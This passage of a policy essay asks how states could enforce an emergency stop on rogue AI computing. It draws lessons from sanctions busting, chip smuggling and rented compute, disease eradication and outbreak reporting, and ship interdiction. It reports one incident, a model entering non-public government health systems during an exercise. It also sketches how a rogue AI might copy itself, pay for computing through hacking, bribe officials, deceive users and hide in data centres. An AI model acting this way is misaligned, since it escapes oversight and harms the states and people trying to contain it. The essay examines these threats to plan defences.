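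The two governments could also agree on the facts but disagree about what they mean. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. EconoTimes reports the incident alongside a warning from Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Washington and Beijing lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system, Beijing might have had to decide within hours whether the cause was an accident, an escaped AI or espionage.

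## How third countries weaken sanctions

Governments have never tried an emergency stop, but they have often tried to cut one country off from goods or money. Both require states to give something up, and a state that stays out can profit from the others' restraint. *Leakage* occurs when a restricted activity moves to places the restriction does not cover. Prices drive leakage. When a ban shrinks the supply of a good to the sanctioned country, buyers there bid up its price, and whoever still sells to them earns more.

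The same could happen to computing during a long stop. Suppose customers spend 100 on rented computing, split equally among five host countries, and keep spending 100 however many hosts remain. Each host earns 20 at first. If one shuts down, the other four earn 25 each, and if four shut down, the last earns 100. In a real emergency some customers would go without, so the last host would gain less, but each country that joined the stop would still make refusal more profitable for those outside it.

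### Trade and aid

The political scientist Bryan Early, in *Busted Sanctions*, distinguishes countries that undermine sanctions through trade from those that do so through foreign aid. The trade is mostly driven by profit. Firms move in when a sanctioned country loses its American suppliers, and their governments protect the business. Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates, made money for decades by re-exporting American goods to Iran. Foreign aid costs the giver money and is given for political reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, supported Cuba because it wanted the American sanctions to fail. Early expects such aid to be much rarer than trade, because a government will give it only if it has a strong political motive, money to spare and no workable way to help through trade.

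Early tested this theory on 96 cases of US sanctions between 1950 and 2002. His Cato Unbound essay, *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (2014), reports that a single country trading heavily on the target's behalf makes sanctions 30% less likely to succeed that year. A 10% chance of success, for example, would fall to 7%. Extra aid of about $230 million in a year makes success 9% less likely and makes the United States 41% more likely to give up without achieving its aims.

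One defector therefore does real damage to sanctions, but it does not eliminate the chance of success as it would with a weakest-link good. The true effect may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because a country that foreign firms want to supply may be harder to coerce for other reasons, such as its wealth.

America's closest military allies are more likely than other countries to undermine its sanctions through trade. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* found this pattern in 77 cases from 1950 to 1990. An alliance gives a country political cover for such trade, and the UAE's trade with Iran grew faster after the UAE formed a military alliance with the United States in 1994. A newer paper, *Do US Military Deployments Reduce Sanctions Busting?*, found that whether hosting American troops reduces sanctions busting depends on the circumstances. States planning an emergency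 stop could not assume that only their rivals would refuse to take part.

Leakage can also change route quickly. In 2012 the European Union cut Iran off from SWIFT, the messaging network that most banks use for international payments. Turkey kept paying for Iranian gas in its own currency, and Iranians used that money to buy gold. Turkish gold exports to Iran reached $1.8 billion in July. When the trade attracted bad publicity, the gold went to Dubai instead, and Turkish gold exports to the UAE rose from $7 million in July to $1.9 billion in August. Most couriers flew with the gold in their hand luggage, within the 50 kilograms per visit that Emirati law allowed. Early warns that even when the United States closes one route, several other countries may be ready to open another.

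### North Korea and Russia

Between 2006 and 2017 the UN Security Council passed ten resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea, and Russia voted for all of them. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The sanctions remained in force, but the UN panel could no longer scrutinize Russia's own trade with North Korea. Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* reports that North Korea sent arms and troops for Russia's war in Ukraine and received fuel and weapons in return.

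In October 2024 the United States and ten other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. It investigates and publishes much as the panel did, but neither Russia nor China belongs to it. The UN committee that oversees the sanctions has also been hampered, and in August 2026 it still had no chair for the year. A body set up to verify an emergency stop would be as vulnerable as the panel was if one participant could end its mandate.

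North Korea can also get money without help from a friendly government. The monitoring team found that North Korean hackers stole at least $1.65 billion between January and September 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US government later put the total for the year at more than $2 billion. A rogue AI with similar hacking skills might be able to pay for computing even if every bank refused to deal with it.

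After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned exports of many goods to Russia, including electronics it could use in weapons. European exports to Turkey, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia then rose sharply, and traders carried some of the goods on to Russia.

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian crude sold for more than $60 a barrel. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers, with obscure owners and insurers outside the West, and sold most of its seaborne crude to India and China. By the end of 2025 the EU had blacklisted more than 500 ships to try to shrink this fleet.

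The trade sanctions on Russia made its trade more expensive but did not stop it. In early 2023 Russia's main export crude sold for at least $20 a barrel less than the international benchmark, and Russia also had to find ships to carry it. AFPC-USA's *The Big Leak*, an interview about an Oxford Economics analysis of trade data, describes the sanctions as failing, but whether they are depends on what they were meant to do.

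### Penalties for third parties

*Secondary sanctions* penalise firms or countries outside a dispute for dealing with the target. Their effect depends on how much the third party has to lose. A bank that earns $1 from Russian customers for every $100 it earns from business in dollars should drop those customers if it sees more than a 1% chance of losing the dollar business. A company founded last month to move goods into Russia has no dollar business to lose. Secondary sanctions therefore tend to drive out large, established firms and leave the trade to small, obscure ones.

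Both effects appeared in the sanctions on Iran. Eric Lorber, replying in the same Cato Unbound exchange, argued that the United States no longer needs to build coalitions, because countries forced to choose between Iran and the American economy will choose the American economy. What happened after the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018 largely supported his argument. Large European companies left Iran, although the EU had forbidden them to comply. Iran's oil exports fell steeply, then recovered over the next few years as small Chinese refineries with little American business bought the oil at a discount.

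In December 2023, the United States threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Within months, banks in Turkey, the UAE and China were delaying or refusing Russian payments, including some for goods that were still legal. Traders turned to smaller banks and to middlemen, who charged more.

In an emergency stop, the threat might work well on the big cloud companies, which have customers and suppliers worldwide. It would have much less effect on the owner of a few hundred smuggled chips. Governments would also have to agree on the penalty beforehand. A firm that already knows the penalty may comply on the first day, but negotiating one after a firm has refused would probably be too late.

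### Smuggled chips

Controls on AI chips are the closest existing parallel to a stop, because they restrict the same hardware. The United States has banned sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing and a third of China's, not counting chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

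Smuggling leaves no public sales records, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method starts from criminal charges and news investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in all were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI guessed that investigators had noticed about a quarter of all diversion, allowed for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, and got about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the amount each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000. The two results are reassuringly close, but both depend heavily on guesswork.

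Other estimates are of the same order of magnitude. CNAS, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Customs records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

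Chip smuggling is hard to stop because it is profitable. Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. A smuggler who buys shipments for 100 each and sells them for 150 breaks even if officials seize one in three. At a price of 200, the smuggler breaks even if they seize half. Transport, bribes and the risk of prison lower these break-even rates, but better enforcement also makes chips scarcer in China, which raises their price and the profit from smuggling them.

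Prosecutors have brought several large smuggling cases. A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, according to the US Department of Justice. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, whom they accuse of running a $2.5 billion scheme through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, Fortune (2026) reports. In August Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 advanced servers and called an Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) describes a $300 million case in which servers allegedly passed through Malaysia and Singapore under false paperwork.

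These cases may deter other smugglers, but they are usually brought after the chips have been shipped. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the arrest.

### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent time on advanced chips over the internet without importing them. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's AI computing from all sources suggests that renting provides the most.

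| Source of China's AI computing | H100-equivalents, central estimate | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

Until November 2026 most of this renting was legal. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of the Chinese company Tencent, which made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, equivalent to roughly 37,500 H100s. In July 2026 a White House official said that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article by the Chinese magazine *Caijing* on Wallstreetcn.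 Data centre insiders told the magazine that many Chinese firms now train their models abroad and run them in China.

Such rentals are a large gap in US export controls, but the controls can still slow Chinese developers while the gap stays open. The controls are therefore not a weakest-link good in Hirshleifer's sense, although Mike Lawler, the congressman behind a bill to restrict the rentals, calls the rentals the "weakest link" in the controls. The House passed his bill 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

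The Commerce Department then acted without waiting for Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the chips are going to an American company. The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which extends the logic of secondary sanctions from firms to governments.

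A week before the rule took effect, Chinese firms were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected tighter restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get a licence. It is too early to know how much computing the rule will cut off.

The rule could make an emergency stop harder in one respect. Countries that host rented chips can cut off access to them, but nobody outside China can do that to a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. Tan notes that restrictions on renting may push Beijing to develop its own chip industry faster, and they would also make smuggling more rewarding. Either change would move computing to places where other states could not switch it off.

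### How much leakage a stop can tolerate

Leaky sanctions can still work because their purpose is to impose costs. *Does Punishing Sanctions Busters Work?* describes the link between the costs sanctions impose and their success as one of the best-supported findings in the field. By that standard, the chip controls achieve something even if a third of the chips in China are smuggled. Buyers there pay up to double for the best hardware, and Nvidia will not repair large clusters of smuggled chips. The main Chinese alternative is weaker. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that Huawei's best chip performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

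An emergency stop has to keep the computing available to a rogue AI or a forbidden project below the danger threshold, and raising its price does not do that. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for six training runs of 100,000 H100s each, or for running about 50,000 copies of a large model. The chips are scattered among many owners, which would hinder a training run but not running copies of a finished model.

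The November rule shows how different the two standards are. Its rental controls apply only to data centres that give Chinese customers more than a set amount of computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit in the government's units, which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) converts to about 760 H100s. That limit is sensible for controls meant to hinder the training of leading models, but 760 chips could still run nearly 60 copies of a large model.

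Sanctions also have much more time to work than an emergency stop on rogue AI computing. According to Early, a target without outside support is most likely to concede between 4 and 10 years after sanctions begin, which leaves years to find and close leaks. If a stop shut down 99% of a rogue AI's copies and the rest doubled every day, the copies would be back to their original number in less than a week.

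One advantage of a short stop is that smugglers need time to respond to higher prices. The Turkish gold trade took about a month to change its route, and few new chips would cross a border in three days. A halt to training that lasted for years would give smugglers as much time as the chip controls have. During a short stop, the danger would come from hardware that had already leaked and from computing that an AI could rent in minutes. Governments would need to know already where the smuggled chips were, and so far they have often learned of shipments only months after delivery.

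## What disease control shows about the last country to cooperate

Sanctions can hurt their target even when some trade gets through, but a campaign to eradicate a disease fails if the disease survives in a single country. Eradication is therefore one of the closest real examples of a weakest-link good. Governments eradicated smallpox, failed to eradicate malaria and yellow fever, and have spent years trying to clear polio from the last two countries where the wild virus is endemic.

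### Why smallpox needed every country

Each country can decide how far to control a disease, but it has to keep paying for that control. Once a disease is eradicated, nobody anywhere catches it, so every country can stop vaccinating. Miller, Barrett and Henderson write in *Control and Eradication* that any country where a disease is endemic "can prevent eradication from being achieved". Henderson led the smallpox campaign, and Scott Barrett is an economist who has written most of the theory on why countries do or don't join such efforts.

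Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* explains that a country can stop a disease from spreading by immunising at least 1 − 1/R₀ of its people, where R₀ is the average number of people one infected person would infect in a wholly unprotected population. R₀ is about 6 for polio, so a country needs to immunise about 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the requirement above 92%. A disease disappears only if every country where it is endemic reaches the required level. Botswana, for example, eliminated smallpox, but the disease later returned from South Africa.

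If eliminating a disease saves a country more than it costs once every other country has done so, countries are in an assurance game and need only trust one another. But each country that eliminates the disease also sends fewer infections abroad, which gives the last country less reason to vaccinate. The last country also counts only its own share of the savings from eradication, so it may refuse even when the world would gain. *Can Economic Analysis Contribute to Disease Elimination and Eradication?* recommends incentives or penalties for the reluctant country in such cases.

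Smallpox was the easier case. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett puts the benefit of eradication at $1.35 billion a year. A permanent saving of that size is worth $45 billion today at a 3% discount rate. International aid to the campaign was $98 million, so the benefits were 459 times the aid. The endemic countries spent about $200 million of their own, and Miller and colleagues get a ratio of 159 to 1 when they include it. An earlier calculation by Barrett gave 90 to 1. Even at a 10% discount rate, the benefits would be about 45 times the full cost.

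Rich countries also gained, although most had already eliminated smallpox at home. The United States saved about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating. That was enough to repay all the international aid in eight months. Donors were still reluctant to pay. The campaign's first budget passed by only two votes at the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. Compulsory contributions to WHO supplied about a third of the aid. The rest was voluntary, and in the first seven years donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

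*Smallpox and Global Governance* points to free riding among the donors. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, finds this puzzling because theory suggests that free riding should not have been a problem when the benefits were so large. The free riding supports Sandler's worry that rich countries will wait for one another to help the weakest link. States planning for an emergency stop could not assume that someone would pay to equip a poor host country just because everyone would gain.

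The last countries with endemic smallpox mostly needed practical help. India had good reason to eliminate the disease whatever others did, but its first campaign, which began soon after WHO adopted the goal of eradication in 1959, failed largely for administrative reasons. Its health planners also had more urgent problems, and eradication would not save money for years. In the 1970s, India's government and WHO sent teams from house to house to find cases, isolate patients and vaccinate the people around them. In Ethiopia, WHO supplied foreign volunteers, vehicles and helicopters. A pause in Sudan's civil war also helped. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

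Smallpox was also unusually easy to find and stop. Everyone who caught it developed a recognisable rash, it spread slowly, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine protected people for years. China eliminated smallpox without international help and before joining WHO, so a country outside the organisation did not necessarily hold back eradication.

### Polio and the Kano boycott

WHO's member states agreed in 1988 to eradicate polio, which was then paralysing about 1,000 children a day in the 125 countries where it was endemic. By 2003 there were fewer than four cases a day, and the disease was still endemic in only six countries.

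In 2003, leaders in the northern Nigerian state of Kano stopped polio vaccination, falsely claiming that the vaccine contained HIV and drugs that caused sterility. People in Kano did have reason to distrust foreign medicine, because Pfizer had run a disputed antibiotic trial on children there in 1996. The European Union then declined to pay for Nigeria's national programme because it believed the money would be wasted.

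Polio spread across Nigeria and abroad. Miller and colleagues give two counts of the countries it reached, one of nine countries that had been free of polio and the other of ten African countries plus Saudi Arabia, Yemen and Indonesia. The virus became established again in several of them, including Chad and Sudan, and health workers had to run special campaigns across an area with more than 300 million people. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004, after officials obtained vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country whose products local leaders were willing to trust.

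One local administration in Nigeria endangered a programme that had cost over $3 billion by refusing to take part, although the national government had not refused. A national promise to join an emergency stop would likewise achieve little if a province, an army unit or a state-owned company controlled the hardware and ignored the order. The acceptance of the Indonesian vaccine also suggests that a sceptical government might accept evidence about a rogue AI from a country it trusts after rejecting the same evidence from Washington or Beijing.

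WHO certified Africa free of wild polio in 2020, but Pakistan and Afghanistan still have cases. Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 cases a year in the early 1990s and 31 in 2025 (Xinhua, *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026*, 2026). It had 11 in 2026 by the start of December (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Afghanistan's cases rose from 21 in 2025 to 42 by 23 October 2026 (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Afghan officials blame the return of many refugees from Pakistan, where the virus still circulates. Together the two countries have had at least 53 cases in 2026, compared with 52 in 2025. Their governments plan to vaccinate at the same time from 12 December because either country can reinfect the other.

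Part of the difficulty of eradicating polio is political. In 2011 the CIA ran a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Pakistan while hunting for Osama bin Laden. The next year a militant commander in North Waziristan banned polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes, and militants have since killed many vaccinators and their guards. Because eradication requires every region to take part, the commander could use his refusal to demand something unrelated to polio. The fake campaign also made real vaccinators look like spies. Inspectors sent to check a shutdown of AI computing would face the same suspicion if governments had ever used such visits to gather other intelligence.

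The economic case for eradicating polio is also weaker than it was for smallpox. Barrett's preliminary work with Michael Hoel found that if every other country eliminated polio, each rich country would want to do so too, but poor countries would not. The cheap oral vaccine contains a live virus that occasionally regains the ability to paralyse, so countries may have to keep vaccinating after the wild virus has gone. They would then lose much of the saving that makes eradication worthwhile. Outside donors have paid more than half the cost of the eradication effort, and the charity Rotary International has provided about a fifth of that outside money.

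Polio is also much harder to find than smallpox, because most infected people have no symptoms. In 2004 laboratory tests showed that one strain had circulated undetected in Sudan for more than three years, and another for nearly five, although the country's surveillance had met the official standards throughout. A government could likewise search its data centres, find nothing and honestly report that they were clear while a rogue AI was hiding in them.

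### The duty to report an outbreak

Eradication campaigns take decades, so outbreaks are a better comparison for the first days of an AI emergency, when other countries depend on one government to tell them what it knows.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. The authorities kept it quiet until February 2003 and understated the number of cases in Beijing until April. By then the disease had spread to several other countries, and it eventually killed nearly 800 people. China had broken no international rule on reporting. The International Health Regulations at the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, as Barrett notes in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods.

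WHO's members replaced those rules in 2005. The new Regulations, in force since 2007, cover any event that might become an international health emergency. A government has to answer four questions about such an event:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

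If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including SARS and smallpox, require notification every time. WHO can also act on press reports and ask a government to confirm them. New regulations bind every member state unless it explicitly rejects them.

Governments have not agreed on a comparable test for AI incidents. The planned US-China channel has no published threshold for an alert. Two governments could use something like the four questions without settling what counts as a rogue AI, but they would still need a way to make each other answer honestly. The Regulations contain no penalty for failing to report, and when COVID-19 appeared in 2019, WHO first learned of it from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website.

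A government can also report an outbreak but withhold what others need to fight it. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus after learning that an Australian company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which Indonesia expected it could not afford. Its complaint was reasonable, but without samples other countries could not track how the virus was changing. The dispute was not settled until 2011, when WHO's members adopted a framework under which drug companies help pay for preparedness and reserve some of their products for WHO in a pandemic.

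The country where a rogue AI first appeared might have similar leverage if it held logs or a captured copy, because foreign experts would want to study them for the system's weaknesses. A government that had seen American or Chinese companies profit from AI while its own country bore the damage might ask for payment before sharing them. Four years of negotiation would be too slow in an emergency.

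### How punishing honest reports causes delay

On 24 November 2021 South Africa told WHO about a new COVID-19 variant, soon named Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the next day, and the United States announced restrictions on eight the day after that. Omicron was already in the Netherlands, where laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at genetic sequencing.

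The Regulations are meant to protect a country that reports. They require travel restrictions to be no more severe than necessary, and governments that impose major ones must give WHO their reasons within 48 hours. But governments can ignore these rules with few consequences, because the countries they restrict usually cannot retaliate.

Suppose a government finds a new variant and expects to lose 100 from travel bans if it reports the variant promptly. If it waits a month, there is a 60% chance that the variant dies out and nobody hears of it. Otherwise the variant spreads, other countries find out, and the government loses 150 through the bans, a worse outbreak and the blame for hiding it. The expected loss from waiting is 40% of 150, or 60, which is less than 100, so the government waits.

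Other countries could try to change this by punishing concealment more heavily. In this example, they would have to raise the cost of being caught from 150 to more than 250. They could instead pay 45 to any government that reports promptly, which would reduce the cost of reporting to 55 and make it the better choice. Many governments already compensate farmers for birds killed to contain bird flu. In 1978, WHO similarly offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case of smallpox.

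Punishing countries for reporting outbreaks also discourages them from looking for outbreaks. South Africa found Omicron quickly because it had invested in sequencing. A country without sequencing would have had nothing to report, and it might reasonably decide not to invest in it.

The host government would face the same strong temptation after an AI escaped. It could hope that the developer's engineers would contain the AI quietly, which would spare the country embarrassment, lost customers and foreign demands for inspection. Delay could also harm everyone else far more than it harmed the host, especially if the AI was copying itself.

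A country that reported a rogue AI on its own computers would be harder to protect from punishment than South Africa would have been after it reported Omicron. The flight bans did little good, so governments could have spared South Africa most of the harm without taking much extra risk. But containing a rogue AI might require cutting the network links of the country that reported it, so other states couldn't credibly promise never to do that. They could still promise to keep any cut as short and narrow as the evidence allowed, and to pay for the damage.

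### What the newer health rules change

WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations in 2024, and most of the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alert, called a "pandemic emergency", a committee to help states carry out their duties, and a mechanism to find money for poorer states. They do more to help countries that cannot comply than to change the incentives of unwilling ones, because they add no penalty for reporting an outbreak late or imposing a needless travel ban.

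WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding instrument, on 20 May 2025, but it is not yet in force. States cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. The Agreement expressly gives WHO no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccinations.

The United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. Argentina also announced in 2025 that it would leave WHO. American researchers can still share what they find, but the United States, which has the largest drug market, will have no duties under the Agreement unless it joins.

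The unfinished annex covers the bargain Indonesia wanted. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Under the Agreement, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline and got another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, describes competing proposals from a group of African states and the European Union. Both include binding contracts with users of pathogen samples and data, but they differ on who would hold the samples and data and when users would start to owe something in return. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that talks in September ended without consensus and that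 negotiators had still not settled whether to exclude influenza viruses. Governments were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, published on 13 November 2026.

In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that the bargain gives poorer countries less leverage than they expect, because companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere. He would impose the obligation when a company seeks approval to sell its product, since governments control approval directly. The same reasoning applies to evidence about a rogue AI. A host state has strong leverage if it has the only copy of the AI, but weak leverage if the AI is running in ten countries.

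### Where the comparison breaks down

A country can vaccinate its people and stay fairly safe from polio even if a neighbour refuses. The Kano boycott did most harm in places where many children were unvaccinated. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) introduces a talk in which Barrett discusses polio eradication alongside asteroid deflection and climate change, each of which gives countries different incentives. Eradication depends on every country, but if one fails, the others can still use the existing vaccine. There is no equivalent protection against a rogue AI. Countries can secure their own computers, but a system running abroad could still find a new flaw in them, deceive the people who use them or attack something else.

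Unlike a virus, a rogue AI could also choose where to go. Suppose 20 countries have equal amounts of computing, one refuses to take part in a stop, and a rogue AI has copies in three of them. If the AI's locations are random, the hold-out state has a 15% chance of having a copy. If the AI learns which country refused and moves there, the chance could approach 100%. The AI might even help create a hold-out by paying officials or spreading a rumour like the one about the vaccine in Kano. A state's refusal could therefore be far more dangerous than its amount of computing suggests.

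Governments would also have much less time to correct a mistake with a rogue AI than with a disease. The intensified smallpox campaign lasted more than ten years, and Africa took another sixteen years to clear wild polio after the Kano boycott ended. Health workers had time to persuade, pay and try again. If a rogue AI could spread for a week using hardware in a state that refused to cooperate, persuading that state later might not undo the damage.

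A state could gain by defecting even from the campaign to eradicate smallpox. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign in 1958, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, later said that the country had secretly produced tonnes of smallpox as a weapon. Eradication made such a weapon more valuable because other countries stopped vaccinating. Similarly, a state that secretly kept a powerful AI running would gain most if everyone else had switched theirs off.

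The United States and Russia still keep official stocks of the smallpox virus, and scientists may be able to rebuild it from its published genome. In 1978, the year after the last natural case, smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. The disease has stayed eradicated, partly because a sample in a guarded freezer does nothing unless somebody releases it. An AI's stored weights are also inactive, but they would be far easier to copy and hide, and anyone with enough chips could start the AI again.

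## How partial coalitions intercept weapons shipments

One or two countries may be enough to stop a weapons shipment, whereas eradicating a disease takes every country where it is endemic. A cargo leaves one state's port, crosses other states' waters, may stop at more ports, and travels on a ship registered in yet another state. If any of these states finds and seizes the cargo, the buyer does not receive it. Interception along a single route is therefore close to a best-shot good. If four states on the route each have an independent 30% chance of catching the shipment, the chance that at least one catches it is 76%.

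However, smugglers choose their routes and will prefer the one with the fewest watchful states. This is why Arce and Sandler could class anti-smuggling treaties as weaker-link goods, even though a single alert port can stop a shipment. A coalition with gaps works well only if smugglers cannot easily go around its members.

### The missiles that went on to Yemen

On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra*, acting on American intelligence, stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 North Korean Scud missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid, which rocket engines use to burn their fuel. Yemen protested that the missiles were its own, part of an old order. On 10 December the White House published a strategy that called interdiction a critical part of its fight against weapons of mass destruction. The next day it released the ship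 with its cargo, explaining that it had the authority to stop and search but "no clear authority to seize the shipment" (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*).

On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. The exceptions include piracy, the slave trade and ships without a nationality, but not weapons trafficking. The Spanish could board the *So San* because its nationality was in doubt. They had no grounds for keeping the missiles they found, because international law did not forbid Yemen to buy them.

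States have much more power over ships in their own ports. In 1999 Indian officials searched a North Korean freighter, the *Ku Wol San*, and confiscated missile parts apparently bound for Pakistan. Their legal ground was that the ship had not declared the parts, and they later said they would have let a properly declared cargo through.

### What the Initiative added

US President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003, partly in response to the *So San*. That September, its first 11 members agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. Members promise to stop suspect ships in their own waters, make suspect aircraft land for inspection, keep traffickers out of their ports, and seriously consider letting other states search ships that fly their flag. The Initiative is not a treaty and has no secretariat or budget. Boese points out in *Key U.S. Interdiction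 Initiative Claim Misrepresented* that it gives governments no new legal powers.

The Proliferation Security Initiative mainly helps governments prepare. Members review their own laws, name officials to receive requests, and hold joint exercises. They had held 13 exercises by the end of 2004, including seven on intercepting ships. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had endorsed its principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018).

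The United States also signed binding boarding agreements with 11 states between 2004 and 2010. Most of these states register ships for foreign owners who want lower taxes or lighter rules. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which had the three largest registries by tonnage, all signed in 2004, so these three agreements covered a large part of the world's merchant shipping.

The Bureau of Nonproliferation's *Proliferation Security Initiative Ship Boarding Agreement with Belize* (2005) sets out how a request works when American officers suspect a Belizean ship in international waters:

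1. The Americans send Belize the ship's name and position and the basis for their suspicion.
2. Belize acknowledges the request within two hours.
3. Within two more hours, Belize decides to search the ship itself, let the Americans search it, search it jointly or refuse. It can also ask for more information or more time.
4. If Belize does not answer and the Americans cannot reach anyone there, they may board the ship to check its papers. If these show that the ship is Belizean, the agreement treats Belize as having authorised a search.
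5. If the Americans find weapons material, they hold the ship and cargo until Belize tells them what they may do next.

Panama and Liberia accepted a simpler rule, under which a request unanswered for two hours counts as consent, according to the Arms Control Association. Before the Initiative, American officials had often tracked an illicit shipment but failed to stop it because "the goods moved faster than the diplomacy" (Tobey 2017, *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*). The agreements replaced negotiation during the crisis with a procedure that should take a few hours.

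Under the agreements, a state can still refuse, but its silence counts as consent. This matters most when an operation needs several states' approval. Suppose ten states must approve, and each has a 10% chance of failing to answer in time and a 1% chance of refusing. The operation would get all ten approvals 31% of the time if silence counted as refusal, and 90% of the time if it counted as consent. Advance consent therefore helps greatly when governments are slow or disorganised, but hardly at all when they are opposed.

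States also gave up little by consenting. The ship usually belongs to a foreigner, and the searchers must try not to delay it unduly and must promptly report what they find. Under the Belize agreement, the flag state also keeps control over what happens to any weapons material found on its ships in international waters. Belize could refuse a particular request during a crisis, but it could not withdraw its consent altogether, because either side must give a year's notice to end the agreement.

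The United States is still signing agreements of this general kind. In May 2026 it signed one with Liberia that lets the two countries' officials sail on each other's vessels for joint operations against illegal fishing, drug trafficking and piracy, according to allAfrica's *Liberia's Blue Economy Receives Boost With Shiprider Agreement*.

### The BBC China and Libya's disarmament

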